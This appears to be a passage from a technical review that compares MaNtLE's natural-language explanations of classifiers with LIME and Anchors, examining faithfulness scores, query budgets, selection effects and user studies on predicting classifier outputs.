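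Menon and colleagues conclude that MaNtLE's explanations are as helpful as human ones because its best result for each task is within 7% of the human result. But on the banknote and liver tasks, LaSQuE did not do much better with either kind of explanation than random guessing, which would be right about half the time on a two-class task. The comparison also has no score for LaSQuE without explanations, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed to its higher scores for tic-tac-toe.

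The human explanations were also a fairly low standard. Across the crowdsourced tasks in the benchmark, people who wrote explanations classified 64% of test examples correctly, and people who only read them classified 55% correctly. On tic-tac-toe, however, readers did about 13 percentage points better than writers. Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava suspect that people can solve that task by common sense without an explanation.

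LaSQuE's limits probably lowered the scores too, since its best version averaged only 61.9% on 16 unfamiliar tasks when given human explanations. The test used the true labels rather than a classifier's predictions, so it measured whether MaNtLE can describe a dataset usefully but didn't test its faithfulness to the classifier.

Some of MaNtLE's individual sentences are more encouraging because they resemble rules that people wrote. In the liver task, one person wrote that being over 40 indicates a liver patient, and MaNtLE wrote that people aged 39 or under are "generally" not patients. In the banknote task, one person wrote that a skewness below 3.80 indicates a real note. MaNtLE wrote that notes with a skewness of 3.049 or less are "occasionally" fake, which means that 80% of them are real.

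### Systems that justify their own answers

Other language models also produce explanations, but most early ones explained their own answers to single questions. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5 to give a label followed by a reason. For a film review that complains about the acting, the model outputs the label "negative" and the explanation "the acting was terrible".

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) presents CAGE, a method for multiple-choice questions in which one language model writes an explanation and a second model reads it before choosing an answer. The explanations helped the second model, raising accuracy on a set of development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. MaNtLE instead explains predictions that the classifier has already made, so its explanations have no effect on the classifier.

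WT5 and CAGE both learned from explanations that people had written, so their reasons may be plausible without being faithful. Narang and colleagues evaluated WT5 by comparing its explanations with human ones and asking five people whether each explanation supported the label. Both tests measure plausibility. Rajani and colleagues also tried a version of CAGE that explains an answer after choosing it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes that this version's explanations were nearly identical to those from a model that was not given the answer, so they may not depend on the answer.

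MaNtLE's training avoids part of this problem because each training sentence states the rule that produced the labels rather than a person's idea of a good reason. With a real classifier, though, many rules may fit the same ten rows, and MaNtLE cannot determine which one the classifier uses.

Menon and colleagues left WT5 and CAGE out of their main comparison, but for one test they trained a WT5-style model and a version of MaNtLE on the same 48,000 artificial tasks with combined conditions. The WT5-style model explained each row separately, and a program kept the explanation that agreed best with the whole set of rows. On new examples from 20 held-out tasks, MaNtLE's explanations gave the right label 93.7% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the WT5-style model's.

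The large gap is unsurprising because a single row with five features and a label contains almost no information about which feature matters, so a model that reads one row at a time has to guess. The test shows that reading the rows together helps, but not that MaNtLE would be better at the task WT5 was designed for. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that WT5 could be adapted in other ways.

The 93.7% result also suggests that T5-Large can learn rules with two conditions when training concentrates on them. MaNtLE's tendency to omit conditions may therefore come from the mix of tasks in its main training set rather than from a limit of the model.

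### What LIME, Anchors and MaNtLE use

MaNtLE differs from LIME and Anchors in the evidence it uses as well as in the form of its explanations.

| | LIME | Anchors | MaNtLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | One input | One input | About ten inputs and their labels |
| Further queries | Usually 5,000 for a table | As many as the search needs | None |
| Produces | A weight for each of a few features | A rule that is enough for the prediction | A sentence with a condition, a quantifier and a label |
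| Does not state | Which other cases the weights apply to | What happens when the rule does not apply | What happens when the condition is not met |

MaNtLE needs no further queries to the classifier, which helps when each query costs money or when an auditor has only a record of past decisions. But unlike LIME and Anchors, it cannot check its rule against further predictions. If two features coincide in all ten rows, as degrees and office jobs did in the earlier example, MaNtLE may name the wrong one.

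MaNtLE's sentence also omits how many of the ten rows met the condition, so "usually" could mean seven cases out of ten or two out of three. A sentence about one feature can also omit another that matters. "If hours greater than 35, then it is usually high" leaves out education, which decides the prediction for everyone who works between 36 and 50 hours. For a graduate who works 36 hours, LIME would give some weight to the degree, and an anchor would have to include it.

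## MaNtLE, LIME and Anchors scored by a program

Menon and colleagues compared the three tools with a program that applied their explanations and counted how often the resulting labels matched the classifier's. Their headline result is that MaNtLE's explanations were 37% more faithful than LIME's and 11% more faithful than Anchors' on the ten examples each explanation was based on. On new examples, Anchors' explanations matched the classifier more often than MaNtLE's.

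### From a sentence to a score

A semantic parser first breaks MaNtLE's sentence into parts that a program can run as a rule. From "If hours greater than 35, then it is usually high", it would extract the condition (hours > 35), the quantifier ("usually") and the label ("high"). This is easier than parsing free-form English because MaNtLE's sentences follow templates. In *CLUES*, Menon and colleagues replaced each comparison sign with a fixed phrase, such as "lesser than or equal to" for ≤, and MaNtLE learned to write in the same style, so the parser mostly has to reverse those replacements.

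The program then uses the rule to label rows. In the income example, everyone who works more than 35 hours gets "high". If everyone else gets "not high", the hours sentence matches nine of the ten rows, as in the previous section.

The quantifier complicates this, and the paper does not explain how the program turns a word such as "usually" into a label. The table shows how many of the ten rows each of two sentences would match under three possible methods. The education sentence is "If education not equal to HS, then it is seldom low".

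| What the program does with the quantifier | Hours sentence ("usually high") | Education sentence ("seldom low") |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 9 | 2 |
| Picks the more likely label | 9 | 8 |
| Picks a label at random with the stated probability | 6.6 on average | 7.4 on average |

Ignoring quantifiers would be a mistake, because "seldom low" would then count as "low". The random method is the one that *CLUES* uses to label its artificial tables. If a sentence matches a share $a$ of the rows without its quantifier, and the quantifier stands for the probability $p$, the expected agreement is

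$$p\,a+(1-p)(1-a)$$

For the hours sentence, this is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so its score could be 90% or 66%, depending on a detail of the scoring program.

On artificial tasks, Menon and colleagues also scored MaNtLE's explanations with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how closely a sentence resembles a reference sentence. These scores were highest for tasks whose true rule had a quantifier, because MaNtLE tends to add one. But the explanations agreed best with the labels on the simplest tasks, which had no quantifiers, negations or combined conditions. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a rule gives the right labels. Real classifiers usually have no reference sentence, so the main comparison uses only labels.

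### The design of the test

The test used three datasets. The Adult census data and the rearrest data also appeared in the Anchors experiments. The third dataset, from the data-science website Kaggle, records whether travelers bought travel insurance. Menon and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, a decision tree, a neural network and a set of boosted trees on each dataset, for a total of 12 classifiers.

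Each classifier used only the five features most informative about the label. This suits MaNtLE, because its artificial training tables also had five features. It also makes a sentence about a single feature more likely to succeed than if the same information were spread over many columns.

For each classifier, Menon and colleagues drew 100 random sets of ten rows from the validation data and collected the classifier's predictions. MaNtLE explained each set directly. LIME and Anchors explained the ten rows, and submodular pick selected from those explanations. The program then scored the explanations on the same ten rows and on separate test rows.

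The researchers set a budget of 15 calls to the classifier to keep the comparison fair to MaNtLE, which makes no further queries. LIME could perturb each row once, and Anchors could use five training examples.

The paper gives two definitions of the score on new rows. Its general description of the metrics defines the score as agreement between the explanation's labels and "ground-truth labels", which normally means the correct answers. Its description of this experiment defines the score as agreement with the classifier's predictions. The second definition is more specific and probably applies here. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, an explanation that reproduces it perfectly would score 100% under the second definition but 80% under the first.

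### How do weights and anchors become labels?

The program uses the parser to get labels from MaNtLE's sentences, but the paper does not say how it used the output of LIME or Anchors. The instructions that Menon and colleagues released with their code list a script that scores MaNtLE with the parser, but none that scores the other two tools.

LIME's linear formula estimates the probability of the label it explains, so a program could assign that label to any row with an estimate above 50%. But submodular pick can select several formulas, and two of them may give the same row different labels. The paper does not say how many formulas the program used or how it resolved these conflicts.

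Anchors raises a different problem, because an anchor says nothing about rows that do not meet its conditions. In the income example, the anchor "education is MS and hours are more than 35, so high" covers three rows and is right about all of them. Its score on the ten rows depends on what happens to the other seven:

| Treatment of the seven rows the anchor does not cover | Agreement |
|---|---|
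| Leave them out | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Give them the other label, "low" | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Count them as misses | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by reporting precision and coverage separately. A single percentage combines the two, and here the choice of method changes the score by up to 70 points. MaNtLE and Anchors differed by an average of only 7 points on the explained examples, so that difference could depend on how the program treated uncovered rows.

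### What the scores were

The table gives the percentage of labels that matched, first on the explained examples and then on new ones. The MaNtLE column shows results for PerFeat, the decoding method that generates a sentence about each feature and keeps the best one.

| Data and classifier | LIME | Anchors | MaNtLE (PerFeat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 51.3, then 50.2 | 80.2, then 70.9 | 74.3, then 57.4 |
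| Adult, decision tree | 53.4, then 49.8 | 57.8, then 52.9 | 74.4, then 54.6 |
| Adult, neural network | 53.9, then 50.8 | 57.3, then 50.7 | 75.1, then 56.5 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 52.8, then 50.0 | 55.3, then 52.1 | 75.0, then 55.9 |
| Travel, logistic regression | 53.0, then 50.6 | 60.6, then 69.6 | 72.6, then 60.2 |
| Travel, decision tree | 54.9, then 54.0 | 73.5, then 71.7 | 71.7, then 60.5 |
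| Travel, neural network | 52.6, then 51.3 | 61.3, then 69.2 | 72.1, then 60.3 |
| Travel, boosted trees | 53.0, then 50.4 | 45.5, then 51.1 | 71.8, then 53.4 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 53.9, then 50.0 | 58.5, then 60.6 | 70.9, then 51.6 |
| Rearrest, decision tree | 51.4, then 50.0 | 76.1, then 58.8 | 69.3, then 51.6 |
| Rearrest, neural network | 51.7, then 50.0 | 77.4, then 58.5 | 69.7, then 51.3 |
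| Rearrest, boosted trees | 50.7, then 50.0 | 76.1, then 58.9 | 69.4, then 51.1 |
| **Average** | **52.7, then 50.6** | **65.0, then 60.4** | **72.2, then 55.4** |

The reported gains of 37% and 11% are relative. MaNtLE averaged 72.2% on the explained examples, which is 1.37 times LIME's 52.7% and 1.11 times Anchors' 65.0%. In absolute terms, a MaNtLE sentence matched an average of 7.2 of the ten rows, compared with 6.5 for Anchors and 5.3 for LIME.

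On new examples, Anchors averaged 5 points higher than MaNtLE, or 9% in relative terms. The paper's abstract does not mention this result. The conclusion is more cautious than the abstract and describes MaNtLE as more faithful than LIME and comparable to Anchors.

The averages also combine scores that differ widely between classifiers. On the explained examples, Anchors beat MaNtLE for five of the 12 classifiers: logistic regression on the Adult data, the decision tree on the travel data, and every classifier except logistic regression on the rearrest data. On new examples, MaNtLE beat Anchors for four: the boosted trees on the travel data, and every classifier except logistic regression on the Adult data. The choice of datasets and classifiers therefore affects which tool has the higher average.

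Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The paper's table has no error margins, but each score on the explained examples comes from 1,000 labels (100 sets of ten), which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points if the labels are independent. Anchors' 1.8-point lead for the decision tree on the travel data could easily be chance, but its 7.7-point lead for the neural network on the rearrest data is unlikely to be.

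MaNtLE beat LIME for all 12 classifiers on both measures, though by less than two points on new rearrest cases. In Menon and colleagues' table, LIME agreed with 53.0% of the explained examples for the boosted trees on the travel data, while Anchors agreed with 45.5%. This contradicts their statement that LIME fell short of Anchors and every version of MaNtLE in all 12 comparisons.

### Compared with guessing

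The table does not include the score of a rule that always gives the same label. Ribeiro and colleagues balanced their datasets so that both labels were equally common, and Menon and colleagues report processing their data the same way. If a classifier's predictions are also evenly split, such a rule agrees with the classifier on about 50% of new examples.

A rule that always gave the more common label among the ten explained examples would match 6.2 of them on average without using any feature, because a random set of ten rows seldom contains exactly five of each label. LIME's average of 5.3 is below this, and Anchors' average of 6.5 is only slightly above it. A score of 65% on so few rows is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the classifier.

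LIME scored exactly 50.0% on new rearrest cases for all four classifiers. This would happen if its explanations gave every new person the same label and the program compared those labels with correct answers that were evenly split. Four classifiers are unlikely to all split their own predictions exactly in half, so the identical scores may mean that the program used the correct answers rather than the classifiers' predictions. The table alone is not enough to confirm either point.

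On the travel insurance data, Anchors also did between 5.6 and 9.0 points better on new examples than on the ones it had explained, for three of the four classifiers. An explainer normally does worse on new examples, so these may have had a different mix of labels. If 70% of them had the same label, for example, always giving that label would score 70%, about the same as Anchors' best results. Without knowing the share of each label, nobody can tell how much of Anchors' lead on this data comes from how its rules use the features.

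### Choosing a sentence on the rows that score it

The first score in the table counts matches on the same ten rows that PerFeat uses to choose MaNtLE's sentence. PerFeat has therefore already picked the candidate sentence that scores highest on the measure the researchers use to compare MaNtLE with LIME and Anchors.

Greedy decoding produces only one sentence, with no selection among candidates, so comparing the decoding methods shows how much the selection contributes. The figures are averages over the four classifiers for each dataset, again with explained examples first and new examples second.

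| Data | Greedy | Beam search | PerFeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 56.4, then 49.3 | 67.7, then 52.2 | 74.7, then 56.1 |
| Travel insurance | 56.9, then 59.2 | 71.6, then 60.8 | 72.1, then 58.6 |
| Rearrest | 53.6, then 51.4 | 69.2, then 52.3 | 69.8, then 51.4 |
| **Average** | **55.6, then 53.3** | **69.5, then 55.1** | **72.2, then 55.4** |

PerFeat raised average agreement over greedy decoding by 16.6 points on the explained examples but by only 2.1 points on new ones. All of the gain on new examples came from the Adult data. On the rearrest data, PerFeat improved agreement by 16 points on the ten explained examples and not at all on new ones. On the travel data, it scored slightly lower than greedy decoding on new examples.

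Without selection, MaNtLE also loses its lead over Anchors. With greedy decoding, it averages 55.6% on the explained examples, nine points below Anchors and only three points above LIME.

Luck alone can produce a high score, as the earlier example of five unrelated features showed. If each of $m$ independent rules is no better than a coin flip, and $X$ is the number of rows out of ten that one rule matches, the best rule matches on average

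$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\Bigl[1-P(X\le k)^m\Bigr]$$

rows. For five rules, this gives the 6.8 from that example. PerFeat's actual averages were 7.2 out of ten on the explained examples and 5.5 out of ten on new ones.

The calculation shows that selection alone could produce most of the difference between 50% and 72%. It does not show that MaNtLE's sentences are random, because real candidates are not independent, and on the Adult data PerFeat chose sentences that also worked better on new rows. The best of 20 independent rules would match an average of 7.9 of the ten rows. Beam search also had 20 candidates but averaged only 7.0, which fits Menon and colleagues' observation that many of these candidates used the same feature.

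Selecting the sentence that best fits the available rows is a sensible way to use MaNtLE, but that sentence's score on those rows is not an unbiased measure of faithfulness. Nor is it fairly comparable with scores from tools whose explanations were not selected in the same way. Submodular pick chooses LIME explanations by the features they contain and anchors by the cases they cover, not by how many of the ten labels they reproduce. A fairer test would also let LIME and Anchors each keep whichever of their ten explanations matched the most labels, or would score all three tools only on new rows.

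The earlier experiment with up to 11 features supports this. As the number of features grew, PerFeat's agreement on the explained examples hardly changed, but its agreement on new examples fell. With 11 features, PerFeat chooses from 11 candidates, and the best of that many coin-flip rules would match 7.5 of the ten rows on average, instead of 6.8. Choosing from more candidates can therefore hide a decline in the quality of the sentences.

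Besides selection, input length may contribute to the decline. Rows with more features take up more of MaNtLE's limited input, and the paper does not report whether the researchers had to shorten the input.

### What 15 queries leave out

LIME usually makes 5,000 perturbations to explain one row of a table, but in this test it made one per row. It therefore had at most two outputs, from the original input and the perturbation, to estimate five feature weights and a constant, and infinitely many combinations of those six values fit two outputs exactly.

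With only one perturbation, LIME cannot find both weights of the first two-feature classifier in the LIME section. That classifier outputs 0.9 for a graduate who works long hours and 0.2 when both features are removed. From these two outputs, LIME can calculate that education and hours together account for 0.7, but not how much each contributes. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.2, but 0.1 and 0.6 would fit just as well. If the perturbation removes only education, LIME can find the weight for education but not for hours.

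The budget also removes the guarantee Anchors is designed to give. Even if the classifier gave the expected label on all five training examples, the lower bound on precision, with the same caution as in the earlier example, would be only $e^{-3/5}$, or about 0.55, compared with the usual threshold of 0.95. Menon and colleagues also describe Anchors as using training rows close to the input, whereas the 2018 method uses perturbations. The rules in this test may therefore differ in several ways from those Anchors normally produces.

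It is unclear how the researchers counted the 15 calls. Perturbing each of the ten rows once takes ten calls. If the ten original predictions also count, LIME made 20 calls, which is over the limit. If they do not, LIME made ten and Anchors made five.

Menon and colleagues defend the small budget because querying a model such as GPT-3 takes money and computing power. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) supports this concern, reporting that one reliable model-agnostic explanation takes thousands of queries, which is too expensive for language models that charge for each use. It proposes explaining a cheaper model and checking whether the explanation also holds for the expensive one. It also describes methods that train a single explainer in advance so that each new explanation costs less. Like these methods, MaNtLE does most of its computation during training.

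Menon and colleagues attribute LIME's low scores to the small number of perturbations. The 12 classifiers in the test were small models that took almost no compute to query, so someone explaining one of them would have no reason to stop at 15 calls. The comparison is therefore relevant to an auditor who has ten recorded predictions and can obtain almost no others, but not to most people who use LIME on tabular data.

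### What happens with more data

In a separate experiment on the Adult data, Menon and colleagues gave LIME and Anchors their full budgets and let MaNtLE use more examples, from 10 up to 1,000. MaNtLE wrote sentences from groups of ten rows, and the program chose the sentence that agreed best with all the rows. PerFeat's agreement improved on both the explained examples and new ones. The researchers describe its performance as comparable to LIME's with a full budget, but do not claim that it matched Anchors.

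With enough queries, LIME was no longer far behind MaNtLE, which had led by 37%, and MaNtLE needed more data to keep up. This may not hold for the other two datasets, because the experiment used only Adult, the one dataset on which PerFeat had clearly improved agreement with new examples in the main test.

MaNtLE still needed far fewer predictions. Even with 1,000 examples, it used only a fifth as many as LIME usually needs for one row.

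The extra rows probably help because they make a lucky choice less likely. Most of them were outside the group MaNtLE used to write a given sentence, so they can show whether the pattern holds beyond that group. The table repeats the coin-flip calculation for five rules and larger numbers of rows.

| Rows used to choose among five coin-flip rules | Average agreement of the best rule on those rows | Expected agreement on new rows |
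|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 50% |

A sentence that matches 70% of the labels on 1,000 rows is very unlikely to do so by chance. But more rows cannot help if all the candidate sentences are similar. Beam search did not improve with more examples, and Menon and colleagues conclude that a varied set of candidates is crucial.

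## Do explanations help people predict a classifier?

Scores from a program that applies explanations do not show whether those explanations help a person. Hase and Bansal tested explanations on trained undergraduates, and Menon and colleagues later used the same setup to compare MaNtLE with LIME and Anchors. LIME made readers better at predicting the classifier in the first study but slightly worse in the second.

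### How the tests work

Hase and Bansal use two tests to measure simulatability gain, the change in a student's accuracy at predicting a classifier's output between a first round without explanations and a second round with them. In the forward test, the student studies 16 examples with their true labels and the classifier's predictions, then predicts from memory the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new cases. The student then studies the same examples with explanations and predicts the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, the student sees a case and the classifier's prediction, then predicts the output for an altered version. The second round repeats this with an explanation of the original prediction.

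Suppose the fictional income classifier predicts "low" for a person with a bachelor's degree who works 30 hours, and a reader has to predict its label for the same person working 40 hours. If a LIME explanation attributes "low" to the short hours, the reader can correctly infer that the label may change to "high". The anchor "hours are 35 or fewer, so low" no longer applies, so it doesn't help the reader predict the new label. If the person instead has a master's degree and still works 30 hours, the anchor applies and gives the right label.

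Real explanations failed in similar ways. One review in the study called a film "bittersweet", and Anchors gave that word as the only condition for the positive prediction. When the study replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, the prediction became negative. The anchor did not cover the altered review, and LIME had given the five words in its explanation such small weights that none of the changes seemed important. After students saw explanations, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

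Hase and Bansal added controls that earlier studies had lacked in whole or in part. They tested students on different cases from the ones explained, because an explanation can give away the answer. LIME, for example, shows the classifier's predicted probability. The round without explanations provided a baseline, and students had to answer every item, unlike those in the 2018 study.

The remaining control was to use equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each label. The neural network for the Adult data was right about 83% of the time, so someone who knew every person's true income could normally predict about 83% of its outputs without understanding the network. After balancing, they would score 50%. But balancing also meant that the classifier's mistakes made up half of the forward test, compared with about a sixth of ordinary cases, so the scores don't show how well people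 would predict the classifier in everyday use.

### A gain for LIME on tabular data

The study collected 2,166 responses from 39 tests, using the Adult data and short excerpts from film reviews. It covered three methods besides LIME and Anchors. Prototype shows a similar known example, Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would change the prediction, and Composite combines the other four. Before seeing explanations, students predicted 70.7% of outputs correctly on the tabular data and 62.7% on the text. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

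| Explanation | Change on tabular data | Change on text |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 (± 8.83) | +0.99 (± 9.58) |
| Anchors | +5.01 (± 8.58) | +1.71 (± 9.43) |
| Prototype | +1.68 (± 10.07) | +3.68 (± 9.67) |
| Decision Boundary | +5.27 (± 10.08) | −1.93 (± 13.25) |
| Composite | +0.33 (± 10.30) | +3.80 (± 11.09) |

Only LIME on tabular data clearly helped people predict the classifier (p = .014). The gain for Anchors could easily be chance (p = .234), and no method clearly helped on text. Composite, which showed several explanations at once, did not clearly help either, even though it included LIME.

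LIME's result is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the table contains ten comparisons. If none of the methods had any effect, the chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons would reach p = .014 is

$$1-(1-0.014)^{10}\approx 0.13$$

or about one in eight. The study was also small. With 39 tests spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, LIME's 179 responses on tabular data probably came from three or four people. Nor does the study show that LIME is better than Anchors. The difference between their gains is 6.2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12.

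Practice may account for part of the gains. Students saw the same learning examples and predicted the same cases in both rounds, and no group did both rounds without explanations. The average gain across all five methods on tabular data was 4.7 points. If some of that came from practice, LIME contributed less than 11 points.

### The MaNtLE study

Menon and colleagues asked 23 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to predict the outputs of several classifiers trained on the Adult data, before and after reading explanations. Unlike in the automated comparison, LIME and Anchors could use as many queries as they needed, so a low limit on queries cannot explain their results here.

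After reading MaNtLE's explanations, workers predicted the classifier more accurately in 46% of cases, compared with 19% for Anchors and 15% for LIME. They became less accurate in 19% of cases with MaNtLE, 31% with Anchors and 38% with LIME. According to the paper's abstract, people predict model behavior better with MaNtLE than with the other tools, but the average accuracies in its appendix are more mixed.

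| Test | Explanation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | MaNtLE | 53.8% | 60.8% | +7.0 |
| Altered inputs | Anchors | 63.1% | 55.4% | −7.7 |
| Altered inputs | LIME | 71.5% | 67.7% | −3.8 |
| Test inputs | MaNtLE | 66.1% | 67.7% | +1.6 |
| Test inputs | Anchors | 67.7% | 63.8% | −3.9 |
| Test inputs | LIME | 60.0% | 56.9% | −3.1 |

Only MaNtLE's readers improved, and they did so on both tests. But on altered inputs, LIME's readers were still more accurate after declining (67.7%) than MaNtLE's readers were after improving (60.8%). The study therefore supports the claim that MaNtLE's explanations improved people's predictions more, but not that its readers always predicted best.

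These percentages seem to come from small samples. Menon and colleagues don't report how many predictions workers made, but the accuracies are consistent with 130 predictions per row of the table, or 13 rounds of ten. The shares of cases in which workers improved are consistent with 26 cases per tool, which would be both tests combined. If so, workers improved in 12 of 26 cases with MaNtLE, 5 with Anchors and 4 with LIME. If the cases were independent, a gap as large as the one between MaNtLE and LIME would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the figure for MaNtLE and Anchors would be about 7%. The cases were probably not independent, because 23 workers must have produced several each.

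The headline percentages also don't reflect the size of each change, so one extra correct prediction counts as much as five. On test inputs, MaNtLE's total gain of 1.6 points would be two more correct predictions out of 130.

### Unequal starting points

Menon and colleagues focus on changes because workers differed in accuracy before they saw any explanation, which makes comparisons of raw accuracy misleading. This is a sensible reason, but subtracting the first score does not remove luck. Suppose a group's accuracy without help is $a$, the explanation adds $g$, and luck adds $e_1$ in the first round and $e_2$ in the second. The scores and their difference are

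$$S_1=a+e_1,\qquad S_2=a+g+e_2,\qquad S_2-S_1=g+e_2-e_1$$

The subtraction removes $a$ but leaves $e_1$, which causes regression to the mean: a group that was unlucky in the first round will tend to improve in the second even if the explanation is useless, and a lucky group will tend to get worse.

On altered inputs, MaNtLE's group started at 53.8%, Anchors' at 63.1% and LIME's at 71.5%, an average of 62.8%. If the groups were equally able and the explanations had no effect, we would expect MaNtLE's group to rise to the average, a gain of 9.0 points, and LIME's to fall to it, a loss of 8.7. MaNtLE's group actually rose by 7.0 points and LIME's fell by 3.8. Luck in the first round could explain both changes, but not the 7.7-point fall in Anchors' group, which started almost exactly at the average.

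This calculation probably exaggerates the problem. With 130 predictions per group, luck alone would not usually produce a gap of almost 18 points, so some groups may really have been more able or had easier cases. On test inputs, regression to the mean would have tended to lower the score of MaNtLE's group, which started above average, and raise the score of LIME's group, which started lowest. Instead, MaNtLE's group improved slightly and LIME's got slightly worse.

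Hase and Bansal checked whether unusually low starting scores could explain their gains. Their largest gains came from groups that started above the average or at most 1.15 points below it, and they used a statistical model that pulled unusually low starting scores towards the average. Menon and colleagues report no such check.

### Which MaNtLE sentences did people read?

The workers read MaNtLE's sentences with percentages in place of quantifiers such as "certainly." For example, "If education not equal to dropout, then income is certainly >50K" became a statement that if the person is not a dropout, 95% of the time their income is above $50,000.

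People in a pilot study had rated uncertain explanations poorly, so the main studies included only MaNtLE sentences with a stated confidence of at least 85%. On the model's scale, only "always", "certainly" and "definitely" reach that level, so the filter removed every sentence with "usually" or "often". The team may also have kept sentences with words such as "never", counting them as confidence in the other label.

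Because of this selection, the study tested only MaNtLE's most definite sentences. Someone using the tool on a new classifier may get a sentence that holds 70% of the time, and the study does not show whether such a sentence would help. The filter also relies on the model's stated confidence, which may be too high. The study used only the Adult data, where people can guess that education and long hours go with a high income.

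### Why did LIME help in one study and not the other?

The two results for LIME may differ partly by chance. People who read LIME explanations in the MaNtLE study lost an average of 3.5 points over the two tests, while the gain in the earlier study could be as small as 2.4 points, given its margin of error. Both studies used the Adult data, so subject matter can't explain the difference, but they differed in several other ways.

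One difference between the studies was who read the explanations. Hase and Bansal chose students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involve probabilities and other quantitative ideas. A screening test removed two people who did not understand the method or the procedure. The students saw LIME's weights with the baseline, the total and the predicted output, which is enough to reconstruct the sum. Menon and colleagues wanted to know how explanations work for people without machine learning expertise, who may find a list of weights confusing.

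The explanations also differed in how much information they gave. Hase and Bansal limited LIME to five features on a version of the Adult data with more than five, so readers could see from its explanations which features to ignore. The classifiers in the MaNtLE study used only five features, so a list of five would have left nothing out. Menon and colleagues also took their explanations from the automated comparison, in which submodular pick had chosen LIME explanations to represent a set of ten rows. Readers may therefore have applied weights calculated for one person to someone quite different.

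Another possible reason is that Menon and colleagues may not have balanced the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, since they don't mention doing so. Without balancing, workers can do well at predicting the classifier by guessing people's real incomes, and an explanation they don't understand may only distract them.

### Weights and rules suit different tasks

The classifier and the task also affect which kind of explanation works best. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compares rules and weights directly, citing the conflicting results for LIME and Anchors as a reason. In it, 340 people predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Some people saw a single set of weights for the whole classifier, others a small decision tree, and others a mixture. The researchers named the labels "Type 1" and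 "Type 2" to keep people from relying on prior knowledge. They also chose cases so that both kinds of explanation matched the classifier 90% of the time.

On the mushroom data, people who could see the rules predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. On the wine data, people predicting from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the data, because the wine classifier's behavior is closer to a simple sum and the mushroom tree is slightly smaller. People also found rules harder to remember than weights. Accuracy with rules was 11 to 15 points lower when people could not see the tree, while accuracy with weights barely changed.

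Interviews with 24 students suggest why. People shown feature weights could skip the arithmetic and remember only that, for example, a wide mushroom cap pointed towards Type 2. With a decision tree, they had to remember each feature and threshold in order, and one wrong number could send them down the wrong branch.

This may help explain the difference between LIME and Anchors in Hase and Bansal's study. Students could not look at the explanations during the forward test but could during the counterfactual test. With both datasets combined, LIME's gain was larger than Anchors' in the forward test (5.7 points against 0.9), while the gains were about equal in the counterfactual test (5.3 and 5.7). The margins of error are too wide to confirm this pattern. If it is real, a single short rule such as MaNtLE's should be easier to remember than a tree or a set of anchors.

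Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked people to change one feature so that the classifier's prediction would change. People found this much harder than predicting an output. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. On the mushroom data, the success rates did not differ significantly. These results cover only people who passed a comprehension test, since the researchers excluded another 300 who failed it.

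All these explanations described the whole classifier, unlike LIME's weights for one prediction. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared both kinds on a fake hotel review detector built on the language model BERT. Crowd workers edited reviews to try to lower the classifier's confidence. Popular explanations of single predictions did not help them, but the weights of a simple model trained to imitate the whole classifier did. This supports giving people an explanation that applies to many cases, although lowering a classifier's confidence is a different task from predicting its label.

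### Do more faithful explanations help people more?

A tool's faithfulness score is useful to readers only if higher scores lead to better understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how correct an explanation was. They showed 200 people wavy curves and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on whether a short stretch of the curve hid a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted where to look but did not show which of the two was there.

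The researchers shifted the highlighted area so that it overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person saw only one level of correctness.

| Overlap with the true location | Average accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%. People predicted more accurately when the explanations were more correct, but the improvement was uneven. The difference between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, and lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference because people's accuracy was already close to chance. Even with perfect explanations, many people stayed near chance while others did very well, so few scored close to the 69% average. Baer and colleagues also found that some people predicted the labels accurately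 but described the wrong pattern when asked how the AI decided.

These percentages measure overlap with a known location, so we cannot apply them directly to the agreement scores in the automated comparison of MaNtLE, LIME and Anchors. But they are a reason to be cautious about gaps like the one between MaNtLE's 72% and Anchors' 65% on the explained examples. An improvement of that size may not help readers, depending on where it falls on the scale and whether they can use the explanation at all.

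### Explanations in words

Recent studies give some support to explanations in words, but none repeats the comparison between a group sentence, LIME and Anchors. The closest is *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), which compared language explanations, feature-importance maps and decision trees for an AI agent. People performed better with language than with feature-importance maps. They were slower with decision trees but made fewer consecutive mistakes, which suggests that a tree made it easier to see why the last decision had been wrong.

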